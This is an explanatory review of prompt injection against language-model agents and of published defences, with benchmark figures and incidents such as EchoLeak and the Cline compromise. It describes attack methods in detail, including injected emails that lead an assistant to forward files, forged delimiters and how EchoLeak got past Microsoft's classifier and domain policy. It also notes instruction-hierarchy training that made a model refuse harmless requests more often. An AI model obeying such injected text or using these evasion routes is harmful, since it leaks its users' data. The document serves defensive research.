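# Defences against prompt injection and the case for open research on them

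## What prompt injection is

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. An attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, and the model follows them as though its user or developer had written them. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that take actions by calling tools, such as sending email, running code or clicking through websites on somebody's behalf. An agent that follows an injected instruction may hand over its user's files rather than just give a bad answer, as a chatbot would. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, has ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications since 2023, according to *Meta SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training a model to resist the attack.

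### How data turns into a command

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and produces the tokens that come next. An agent runs a language model in a loop. The sequence starts with the developer's system prompt, which describes the job, lists the available tools and gives the format for calling them. The user's request follows. To use a tool, the model writes a call in that format, naming the tool and its arguments. Ordinary software detects the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the end of the sequence, and the model continues with another call or an answer. Special markers separate the parts, but the markers are also tokens, and the model receives everything as one sequence.

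Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's emails. One email, from a stranger, contains an instruction for AI assistants to forward the user's contracts folder to an outside address.

1. The sequence holds the system prompt and the user's request, both from people the agent should obey.
2. The model writes a call to the tool that fetches email, which is what the user wanted.
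3. The software fetches twelve emails and appends them. The stranger's line is now in the sequence, and it is still only data. A summary could quote it and do no harm.
4. The model produces its next tokens. If they form a summary, the attack has failed. If they form a call to open the contracts folder and then a call to send it off, the stranger's line has become a command.
5. The software runs those calls with the user's own permissions, because nothing in a tool call shows whose idea it was.

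The switch happens inside the model at step four, where there is no line of code for a programmer to correct. Chen and colleagues say the weakness arises because developers train models to look for instructions in their input and follow them, and the models do the same with retrieved text. A flat rule against acting on anything in an email would not work either, because a user may say "do what my manager asks in her last message", and then the agent should follow the email.

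### Who the attacker is

In the inbox example, the user, the developer and the company that supplies the model are all honest, and the attack comes only from the environment. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and Chen and colleagues use "prompt injection" only for this kind of attack. Any text that neither the user nor the developer wrote or vouched for is untrusted data, regardless of who sent it or how harmless it looks.

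In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types instructions meant to override the developer's system prompt, for example to make a shop's chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. A jailbreak also involves a malicious user, who wants the model to break its developer's rules, for example by explaining how to build a weapon. People use the two terms loosely, and Google has described direct injection as what happens when a user "jailbreaks" a chatbot.

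The difference matters for defence because a developer can train a model to refuse weapon-building advice whoever asks for it, but forwarding a folder of contracts is fine when the user wants it. It is wrong in the example only because of where the request came from. So a model that refuses every dangerous question can still be an easy target for indirect injection.

### The comparison with SQL injection

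Prompt injection resembles an older problem called SQL injection. A website that looks up customers by name might build its query by inserting the visitor's text into a line of SQL, a language for querying databases. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by some SQL can end the name early, and the database then runs the rest as part of the query. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this. The program sends the database a template with a gap for the name, and the database parses the template and determines what the query will do before it receives the name. It then treats the name as a value, whatever characters it contains. If the visitor types SQL, the database just searches for a customer whose name is that text.

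A language model has no parser that fixes the meaning of the instructions before the data arrives. Instructions and data come through the same channel, both as ordinary language. Software can stop an email from forging role markers, but the markers only indicate where the email begins. Whether the model then treats the email as mere data depends on habits it learned in training, which can fail on wording that nobody tried. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, said at a conference in June 2026 that nothing reliably enforces a privilege boundary between the system prompt, the user's query and retrieved content (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Researchers disagree about whether a complete fix is possible. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, denies that this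 is a problem one can "solve" and leave behind.

### From a name to a real product

The name comes from the comparison with SQL injection. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that a user could get GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to drop its developer's instructions by telling it to. The next day the programmer Simon Willison named the trick prompt injection in a blog post. These were direct attacks, and the worst result was usually an embarrassing reply from a chatbot. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described the indirect form in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). They showed that an attacker can inject instructions without access to the application, by leaving text where the application will later retrieve it. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications of their own, and foresaw data theft and injections that spread from one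 system to the next.

Products with tools then arrived faster than defences did. In August 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger set out to publish one vulnerability report a day. By the middle of the month, according to *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025), Rehberger had covered ChatGPT, Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and several other agents. Willison called the vulnerabilities "classic prompt injection problems" almost three years after such problems were first discussed.

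The best-known case from that year is EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an organisation's email and documents. An attacker sent an email containing instructions. When Copilot drew on that email while answering the user, it followed the instructions, gathered other data it could reach, and encoded the data into a web request that the attacker could observe. The user did not have to click anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, lists the protections the attack got past: Microsoft's classifier for catching injections, a step that removed suspicious links from Copilot's output, and a policy that blocked requests to unknown domains. The attack evaded the policy by sending the data through a Microsoft service that the policy allowed.

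Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports both scores and adds that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and knew of no attack on a customer. Researchers found EchoLeak by looking for such flaws, so it shows that a widely used product was open to silent data theft but is not evidence that criminals were exploiting it.

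### Attacks in the wild

The best count of prompt injections planted by attackers and others comes from Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl of the public web for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, then checked the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials and news stories about the attack. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. They found about 3,300 more through two search engines for internet-connected machines.

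Of the 15,387 injections in the combined set, 8,894 are meant to disrupt whatever system reads them, typically by making it print junk. Another 4,093 tell AI systems to leave personal or copyrighted material alone, and 3,096 are meant to expose automated visitors, for example by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a giveaway word. (An injection can count under several headings.) Only 13 are meant to steal data, and nine of those target only the system prompt. Site operators had put up about four-fifths of the injections in the web crawl, so much of what Khodayari and colleagues found reflects a conflict between site operators and those who scrape their sites.

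They also tested whether the injections work by giving 13 models 100 of the affected pages in four formats and asking for a summary each time. Small models followed the injection in 8% of runs when the page came as plain text. Closed commercial models followed it in 0.6% of runs across all formats. In six runs, the model flagged the injection but still followed it. These tests covered only summarisation without tools, so they provide little evidence of how often a full agent would take a harmful action.

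Google ran a similar search and also found mainly pranks and attempts to game search results, with a few crude attempts at data theft. Its count of malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the total remained very small, and Google published no absolute numbers. Other reports come from firms that sell protection. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 described a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to get it past an AI reviewer in *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), but said it knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad checker. Zscaler found sites with hidden text intended to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, 2026).

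None of these searches covers private email, the route EchoLeak used, and they can miss sites that show an injection only to suspected AI agents. The low counts are therefore reassuring mainly about the open web.

At least one incident in 2026 had real effects. Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool, had set up an agent to sort bug reports on its public code repository. Anyone with an account could file a report, and the agent could run shell commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed that this exposed the company's publishing credentials to attackers. He reported the problem on 1 January and got no answer until he went public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent but deleted the wrong credential. On 17 February somebody used the credential that was still active to publish an unauthorised version of the tool, which stayed up for about eight hours and installed an extra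 program on users' machines. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes that program as legitimate software and found no theft of user data. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a figure of about 4,000 downloads and an account in which an injected bug-report title gave the attacker the credential. Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) calls the bug-sorting agent "the most obvious path" but notes that nobody has confirmed it.

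In the most recent case, the injected instructions came from a legitimate company rather than a criminal. In December 2026 a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool responded to routine queries with text instructing AI agents to send back the user's login name, the machine's internet address and the agent's own instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company called this a measure against automated abuse and promised to stop, and that there is no sign that any agent complied. A developer who trusted all output from a reputable supplier's tool would have had no protection.

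### Measuring attacks and defences

Work on defences repeatedly uses two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker gets what they want. Utility is how well the system does its legitimate work, with or without a defence.

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. Chen and colleagues tested one undefended model, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, on four sets of injections, which succeeded 93.8%, 88.4%, 52.7% and 19.6% of the time. The highest figure is the worst result among three phrasings on 208 tasks, where the injection only asks the model to start its answer with a fixed word. The lowest comes from 31,000 samples in which a second language model judged whether the answer responded to the injection.

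The number of attempts matters as much. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, an attacker with *k* attempts gets through at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a 1% success rate and a hundred attempts, that is about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since a defence that stops one email will probably stop a near-copy, but a 1% success rate is not much of an obstacle to an attacker who can send a hundred different emails.

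Tests of a defence also differ in what the attacker knows. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks written without knowledge of the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker keeps revising the attack against the particular defence until it works or the budget runs out. Static tests take little effort to run and let researchers compare systems, but a real attacker who runs into a defence will usually try something else, which a static test doesn't measure.

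AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the benchmark researchers use most often for agents. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, a Slack-style chat, a travel agency and a bank) with working tools and made-up data. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or finding a free slot in a calendar, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal from the same setting gives 629 security cases. In each case, AgentDojo plants the attack in data the agent will read during the task, such as an email or the description of a payment. When the agent has finished, ordinary code checks the state of the simulation to see, for example, whether the agent paid the bill and whether it sent money to the attacker. The designers avoided using a language model as judge, partly because an injection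 might fool the judge too.

Three scores come out:

- utility without attack, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes;
- utility under attack, the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted;
- attack success rate, the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal comes about.

The scores only make sense together, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. A weak model can also look safe because it is unable to carry out the attacker's instructions. In the original experiments, the best agents completed fewer than 66% of the tasks without an attack, and attacks on them succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are of historical interest.

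Researchers can add their own attacks to AgentDojo, but testing a defence only against the built-in attacks is a static test. Few of AgentDojo's user tasks require the agent to follow instructions it finds in data, so a defence that makes the agent ignore all such instructions loses less utility there than it would in an office where people delegate by email.

### Where a defence can act

The inbox example also shows where defences could be applied. An input-level defence works at step three, before the model acts on the text. It may mark the emails as untrusted, rewrite them, or pass them to a detector, a separate model that classifies text as an injection or as harmless and can discard the stranger's message. A model-level defence works at step four. The developer trains the model to write the summary even when the emails contain the stranger's line. A system-level defence works at step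 five, in the ordinary software around the model, which might refuse to send files to an unknown address or ask the user first.

Chen and colleagues classify defences differently, counting detectors and warning prompts as system-level. Separating these from system-level defences is useful because they fail differently. A detector has to recognise the attack, whereas software that blocks all mail to unknown addresses works whatever the attack looks like, unless its rules can be bypassed. In EchoLeak, the attacker had to get past both Microsoft's classifier at the input level and the link and domain restrictions at the system level, and succeeded.

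## Marking and filtering untrusted text

Input-level defences work without changing the model's weights. The simplest ones change only the wording and layout of the prompt. The most elaborate ones rerun part of the agent's work to find out which text led to an action.

### Changing the prompt

Sandwiching repeats the user's task after the untrusted data. In the inbox example, the model would read the request for a summary, then the twelve emails, then the request again, so the stranger's line would no longer be the most recent instruction. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, tested this on AgentDojo with three families of built-in attacks. On GPT-4o, the average attack success rate fell from 26.2% to 18.6%, and utility without an attack rose from 78.4% to 84.5%, presumably because the reminder keeps the model on its task. On Qwen3-Max, a stronger model, attack success fell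 only from 33.2% to 29.8%. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, got a bigger reduction on the smaller Qwen3 32B, from 29.8% to 16.9% against AgentDojo's strongest attack, but utility fell by six points. Sandwiching is worth using even with that loss, but it cut the attack success rate by less than half on all three models.

Spotlighting marks the untrusted text itself. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three forms. In each, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model never to obey instructions inside the marked text. An email that reads "The meeting moved to Tuesday." would reach the model like this:

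| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<<The meeting moved to Tuesday.>>` |
| Datamarking | `The^meeting^moved^to^Tuesday.` |
| Encoding (base64) | `VGhlIG1lZXRpbmcgbW92ZWQgdG8gVHVlc2RheS4=` |

Delimiting marks only the start and end of the email. Datamarking puts a mark between all the words, so every part of the email shows where it came from. Encoding turns the whole email into a code that a capable model can read but that looks nothing like an ordinary instruction.

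Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested the three forms on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword and nothing else. They counted an attack as successful only if the model dropped its task completely. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and no defence, more than half the attacks succeeded. A warning in the system prompt, without any marks, made almost no difference. Delimiting cut the rate by about half. Datamarking cut it to 3.1% for summarising the document and 8.0% for answering questions about it. Encoding cut it to 0.0% and 1.8% on the same tasks. Datamarking did not lower scores on four standard language benchmarks. Encoding lowered GPT-4's scores only a little, but it lowered those of GPT-3.5 Turbo a lot, as that model made mistakes in decoding.

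Each form has a loophole. An attacker who knows the closing delimiter can write it into the email, and whatever follows will seem to be outside the marked text. If the delimiter is five characters drawn at random from a set of twenty, the attacker has one chance in 3.2 million of guessing it. If datamarking only replaces spaces, text without spaces carries no marks, so Hines and colleagues recommend putting marks at random positions. If the defence encodes text with ROT13, which shifts each letter by 13 places, an attacker could send text already shifted and the defence would turn it back into plain English, a flaw that Base64 does not have.

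Later tests have been much less favourable, but most of them covered delimiting, which Hines and colleagues advise against. Zhang and colleagues found that delimiting left the average attack success rate on GPT-4o at 27.3%, slightly higher than with no defence. We can infer little from this about datamarking or encoding. But the original results for those two methods come from one simple attack on 2023 models, in tasks without tools, so they are not good evidence about a current agent.

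Hines and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why spotlighting helps. Google tested a version that inserts a mark every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this version works mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger the model. If so, the marks help more by garbling familiar attack wording than by showing the model where text came from, and they would do little to weaken an injection that lacks such wording.

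### Small classifiers

A detector decides whether text is malicious, so the agent's model doesn't have to. Meta's Prompt Guard is a typical small detector. According to *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the model card for the larger current version, Meta started with mDeBERTa, a compact open language model from Microsoft, and trained it on labelled text. The harmless examples were web text, user prompts and ordinary instructions. The malicious examples were known injections and jailbreaks, injections that Meta generated, and material from red teaming earlier versions. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives malicious text a high score and harmless text a low one. An extra term in the training objective reduces false alarms on kinds of text that the training data did not cover.

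The finished classifier receives a string of up to 512 tokens, less than a page of this text, and returns a score between 0 and 1. *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta's developer guide, reports a score of 0.001 for a plain greeting and 1.000 for a sentence that openly tells the model to drop its instructions. Longer documents must be split into segments, which the classifier can score in parallel. It receives only the string, with no information about what the user asked for or who sent the email.

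The developer chooses a threshold, and the software blocks or reports any text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text, so a detector's results should include both rates. Meta reports that Prompt Guard 2 catches 97.5% of direct jailbreaks in English at the threshold where it flags 1% of harmless prompts. On AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection against agents, it prevented 81.2% of attacks and reduced utility by 3%.

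Small classifiers tend to treat certain words as signs of an attack. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, wrote 339 harmless sentences containing trigger words common in injections, such as "ignore", and ran several detectors on them. They also trained their own detector, now called PIGuard, starting with 61,089 harmless samples and 15,666 injections. After a first round of training, they fed the classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts using those tokens, added the texts to the data and trained again from scratch. This raised accuracy on harmless sentences with trigger words from 64% to 87%.

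The table gives their results as errors. The missed attacks come from two public collections, and GPT-4o is included as an example of a large general model used as a detector.

| Detector | Attacks missed | False alarms, ordinary text | False alarms, text with trigger words | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 3% | 73% | 99% | 15 ms |
| ProtectAI v2 | 51% | 14% | 43% | 16 ms |
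| Lakera Guard | 47% | 9% | 12% | 710 ms |
| PIGuard | 23% | 14% | 13% | 15 ms |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 9% | 13% | 7,900 ms |

The first Prompt Guard missed almost no injections because it flagged nearly all text, including harmless text. PIGuard performed almost as well as GPT-4o in about one five-hundredth of the time, but it still blocked one ordinary text in seven, which makes it hard to use in practice.

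### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better detector runs into the rarity of attacks. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. Out of a million documents:

- 100 contain an injection, and the detector flags 95 of them;
- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

That makes 10,094 alarms, of which 95 are real, or about 1 in 106. If *π* is the share of documents that contain an injection, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is *dπ* / (*dπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)). For half the alarms to be real in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one harmless document in a hundred to about one in 10,500. On the open web, where Khodayari and colleagues counted eight pages with injections per million, about one alarm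 in 1,300 would be real, and most of those would be pranks or notices to scrapers.

No one will review 106 alarms to find one attack, so in practice the software has to act automatically. If it removes whatever the detector flags, every false alarm deletes text that the user may need. At a 1% false-alarm rate, and if errors are independent, an agent that reads twenty harmless documents for one task would lose at least one of them 18% of the time. Losses were much heavier on the AgentDojo benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues put a DeBERTa classifier in front of GPT-4o, the classifier intervened in 65% of the tasks that contained no attack, and utility fell from 78.4% to 41.2%.

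Filters that take little compute are still useful. They reliably stop copies of well-known attacks, which attackers can send in bulk for free, and their alarms can alert an operator to attempted attacks. Operators can also use them to select documents for a slower check that takes more compute. In the example, a second detector would only have to examine the 10,094 flagged documents instead of a million. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about 47% of the documents flagged by both would contain injections, and the pair would still catch 90% of injections. Two detectors trained on similar data will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller.

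### When an injection reads like office mail

Some injections contain nothing for a classifier to recognise. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example worded as company policy. It says that after a new colleague joins the chat system, procedure requires somebody to collect the messages from every channel and send them to an outside address for an audit. The injection doesn't demand that anything be ignored, and its formatting is ordinary. It got past PromptArmor, a defence that uses a large language model to find and remove injected instructions. PromptArmor outperformed most of the trained classifiers in the same study.

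Real companies send notes like that. Whether this one is an attack depends on who wrote it, who owns the address and what the user asked the agent to do, and none of that is in the wording. A classifier strict enough to block it would also block many legitimate messages. Meta's first Prompt Guard had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions. Meta dropped the label from the second version because the category was "too broad to be useful", and the current model is meant to detect only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions.

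In tests by He and colleagues with Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, the Prompt Guard classifier missed many of the attacks that worked. Attacks that pose as an important message from the user succeeded 33.0% of the time without a defence and 19.8% with Prompt Guard. The classifier made almost no difference to blunt attacks telling the model to ignore its instructions, which the model already resisted. These succeeded 1.5% of the time without a defence and 1.4% with Prompt Guard.

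### Tests with a hidden part

Another approach is to test how a text affects a model. In known-answer detection, the software gives a separate model a random string, the secret key, and tells it to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, which is the email being checked. If the model repeats the key, the email did not override the instruction. If it returns something else, it has probably followed an instruction in the email. The key is new each time, so the attacker cannot write the right answer into the email.

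An ordinary model is not ideal for known-answer detection, since it may resist an injection that the agent's own model would follow. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) therefore deliberately trains a detection model to follow injections easily. The training alternates between two steps. First, an optimiser searches for injections that control the main model but still let the detection model repeat the key. Then the detection model is retrained so that it fails to repeat the key when those injections are present but still repeats it when the text is clean. In tests with seven tasks and nine existing attacks, false alarms were close to zero and the detector missed at most 7% of injections, whereas known-answer detection with an ordinary model missed up to 21% of those made by optimisation.

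DataSentinel is weaker when the attacker wants the model to do the same task but give a different answer, such as labelling a spam message as harmless. It also did little to protect agents when He and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it only reduced the average attack success rate from 16.9% to 14.0%. Liu and colleagues used tasks such as classifying or summarising a text, so their error rates are a poor guide to how it performs on tool results.

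*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests the agent's own behaviour, based on the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends on the injected text and hardly at all on the user's request. At each step, MELON runs the model a second time with the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a neutral task that normally needs no tools. In the inbox example, both runs would produce a call to forward the contracts folder. Nobody asked for that in the second run, so the call must come from the emails, and MELON raises an alarm.

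The second run has no real task to finish, so it may carry out the injection several steps before the normal run does. MELON therefore stores every tool call from the second run and compares each new call in the normal run with all of them. To measure how similar two calls are, it uses a text-embedding model, which turns each call into a list of numbers. A call that appears only in the second run does not trigger an alarm, because the injection has not affected the real agent and stopping the agent would only interrupt the user.

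Zhu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.32% and utility of 68.7% on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using a version of MELON that also adds a defensive prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested the same version with the same model on a later release of the benchmark and got an attack success rate of 1.2% and utility under attack of 45.1%. Most of the utility is lost because MELON usually ends the user's task when it finds an attack. MELON would probably also raise a false alarm when the user has told the agent to do what an email asks, since both runs might then legitimately produce the same call.

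### Parsing results and tracing causes

Yu and colleagues try to keep the attacker's text from reaching the agent at all by parsing tool results. Before a tool runs, they have the model specify the expected data, along with its format and limits. After the tool runs, a separate call to the model extracts only that data from the result. If the agent needs a colleague's email address, it receives the address but not the rest of the contact record, such as an instruction in the comments field.

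This does not work when the agent needs a whole document, as in a summary. A second module then shows the model the text alone. If the model responds with a tool call, the module either rejects the text or has the model cut out the part that caused the call. With both modules in place, AgentDojo's strongest attack succeeded at most 0.5% of the time on three open-weight models, against 22% to 30% without a defence. But on Qwen3 32B, utility without an attack fell from 83.5% to 45.4% or lower, depending on the order of the modules, because the extra processing removed information that the agent needed.

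AttriGuard lets the agent read everything and then checks each tool call for its cause. Where MELON removes the user's request and looks for calls that remain, AttriGuard keeps the request, weakens the outside text and looks for calls that vanish. He and colleagues define the influence of the outside text on a call *c* as

log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*),

where *p*(*c*) is the probability of the call when the model reads the text as it arrived, and *p*₀(*c*) the probability when the text still supplies facts but can no longer steer the agent. If an email raises the chance of a call from 1% to 90%, the difference is log 90, or about 4.5. Commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard runs the step again and checks whether the call still appears.

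A language model rewrites the tool results for the second run, turning code-like structures into prose and commands into reports. The stranger's line, for example, becomes a statement that the email says somebody should forward the contracts folder. A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary. The agent's earlier actions stay the same in both runs, so small differences in planning don't build up and cause false alarms. If the second run contains the same tool call with the same arguments, the call goes ahead. If only the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. If the call is missing from the second run, AttriGuard blocks the original call and the agent continues with a warning.

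AgentSentry adds a repair. Each time a tool returns text, it goes through these steps without running any further tool:

1. A fixed question replaces the user's request and directs the model to quote any passage that tries to control the agent, along with the action it would cause.
2. Ordinary software deletes the quoted passages from a copy of the text.
3. The model chooses its next action again, with the user's real request and the cleaned copy.
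4. If the action it had first proposed is now gone, and the deleted passages also account for the action found in step one, AgentSentry treats the agent as hijacked. The agent then continues from the cleaned copy.

AgentSentry also follows the results over three successive steps to catch injections that take effect slowly. Zhang and colleagues report no successful attack in 949 AgentDojo cases on each of three models, which puts the true success rate for those attacks below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. Average utility under attack was 76.1%, and AgentSentry intervened in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. Most of the benefit to the user comes from the repair. On attacked office tasks with Qwen3-Max, utility was 92.3% with the repair and 55.4% when AgentSentry stopped at an alarm. In longer workflows, where the injection had to survive many steps or was spread over several documents, 11 of 96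 attacks succeeded.

He and colleagues ran most of the defences in this section on the same AgentDojo cases, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and four static attacks:

| Defence | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 42.7% | 16.9% |
| Sandwiching | 62.0% | 48.5% | 15.2% |
| Spotlighting | 56.5% | 41.6% | 18.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 40.2% | 34.6% | 9.6% |
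| PIGuard | 34.8% | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| DataSentinel | 51.1% | 32.1% | 14.0% |
| MELON | 54.4% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 52.3% | 0.0% |

The first column is based on only 92 user tasks, so each task is worth about one percentage point. The results also depend on the model. With Llama 3.3 70B, attacks on MELON succeeded 10.5% of the time.

AttriGuard's perfect score comes from its designers, He and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues measured an average attack success rate between 1.5% and 7.3%, depending on the model, and found that AttriGuard intervened in 21% to 26% of harmless tasks. The two groups used different models, and He and colleagues left out cases they considered outside AttriGuard's purpose, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to the defence. AgentSentry's score of zero also comes from its designers. All these rates come from static tests, and several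 of the defences do far worse against adaptive attacks.

Running steps twice slows the agent down. AttriGuard raised the average time for an AgentDojo task with Gemini 2.5 Flash from 11 to 32 seconds, and AgentSentry raised it from 17 to 38 seconds on harmless tasks with Qwen3-Max. That delay may be acceptable for an agent that works in the background, but less so when a person is waiting.

A false fact can get past all three of the 2026 methods. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay a doctor, but an attacker has planted their own email address as the doctor's. The address has the right format, so the parser passes it on. It also contains no command for AgentSentry to delete. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 19 tailored attacks worked on the undefended agent, and two of them also beat AgentSentry. Both supplied a false recipient in this way. The work by He and colleagues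 excludes cases where the user lets outside text decide the detail that the attacker wants to change. Catching the switch requires a trusted record of the doctor's real address, which the agent cannot get from the text it is checking.

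## Training models to ignore instructions in data

Detectors and second runs add work every time an agent reads something. With a model-level defence, the developer instead changes the model's weights in advance, so the model runs at its normal speed. Each training example pairs text that contains an instruction with an answer that doesn't follow it. The methods differ mainly in how researchers build these examples and in what the training rewards.

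### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI published the best-known early method in April 2024. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the parts of a model's input by privilege, much as an operating system gives some programs more rights than others. The developer's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier output and then tool results.

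The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the instructions above it, such as a user's request that a car dealer's chatbot speak Spanish. It should ignore a lower-ranked instruction that conflicts with those above it or has nothing to do with them, and refuse only when it has no other way to proceed.

Wallace and colleagues trained the model differently for instructions it should follow and instructions it should ignore. For the first kind, they had a language model write compound requests, such as a request for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, and split them into pieces. They placed the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to respond as if the whole request had come from the top. For the second kind, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the instructions. For web browsing, another model wrote the injections.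 It learned to do so by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error that rewarded it for misleading the target model.

After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attacks better on all the main tests, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack absent from the training data, such as injections in the results of tools other than the browser. A system prompt that stated the same priorities helped much less. The trained model did worse on two tests of harmless requests that look like attacks, refusing or ignoring them more often than before.

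For tool results, Wallace and colleagues stopped distinguishing instructions that fit the user's request from those that conflict with it. They trained the model to ignore every instruction on a web page. This is appropriate when a user wants a page summarized, but not when a user wants the model to carry out instructions in an email.

OpenAI used the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini, and *When Context Gets Root* (2026) says providers now train models this way deliberately. It also points out that, because the model gives more influence to text with a privileged label, training meant to contain tool results instead gives them more influence when an application mislabels them or their labels are convincingly forged. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, compared with three or four in earlier published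 recipes, and penalises more serious violations more heavily.

### StruQ

OpenAI did not release its training data or code, so most of what outsiders know about such training comes from a series of open experiments at the University of California, Berkeley, all involving Sizhe Chen and David Wagner. The series began two months before OpenAI's paper with *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), which proposed giving a model its instructions and data through two separate channels, as a parameterised query does for a database.

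Ordinary software handles part of this defence. The application passes the trusted prompt and the untrusted data separately to a front end, which joins them with delimiters made of reserved tokens that have no other use. The front end deletes any copies of the delimiters from the data and repeats the deletion until none remain, because removing one copy can join the two halves of another. This prevents an attacker from forging the boundary between prompt and data, but the model must still be trained to ignore instructions in the data.

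Chen and colleagues started with Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers, some of which come with a piece of data to work on. They changed the samples as follows:

- Half stayed as they were, to preserve the model's usefulness.
- In a quarter, they added the instruction from another random sample to the end of the data.
- In the remaining quarter, they first added a fake answer to the real task and some imitation delimiters, so that the added instruction looked like the start of a new request.

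The target answer always responds only to the genuine instruction. Samples without data stayed unchanged, since there is nowhere in them to insert an injection. Nobody had to write malicious text, because any instruction placed in the data can serve as an injection.

StruQ was tested on Llama 7B and Mistral 7B with 208 documents, each containing an injection that asked the model to print a fixed word. The strongest handwritten attack imitated the real delimiters and succeeded 96% of the time on both undefended models. With StruQ it never succeeded, and no handwritten attack did better than 2%. Utility, measured as the share of requests on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to an older reference model's, went from 67.2% to 67.6% for Llama and from 80.0% to 78.7% for Mistral. StruQ did much worse against injections that a search algorithm had tuned to each document using the model's gradients.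 These still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

### SecAlign and its loss function

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trace this weakness to the training target. StruQ raises the probability of one good answer. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens there are *V*^*L* possible answers of length *L*, so making one of them more likely has little effect on the particular answer that the attacker wants. SecAlign therefore trains on both answers, and teaches the model to prefer one and avoid the other. A training example comes about like this:

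1. Take a sample that has data. The instruction might ask for a Python function, and the data might describe its job, which is to test whether a number is prime.
2. Pick another sample at random, such as a question about whether dinosaurs exist, and add it to the end of the data.
3. Use the first sample's answer, the Python function, as the preferred response.
4. Use the other sample's answer, that dinosaurs are extinct, as the rejected response.

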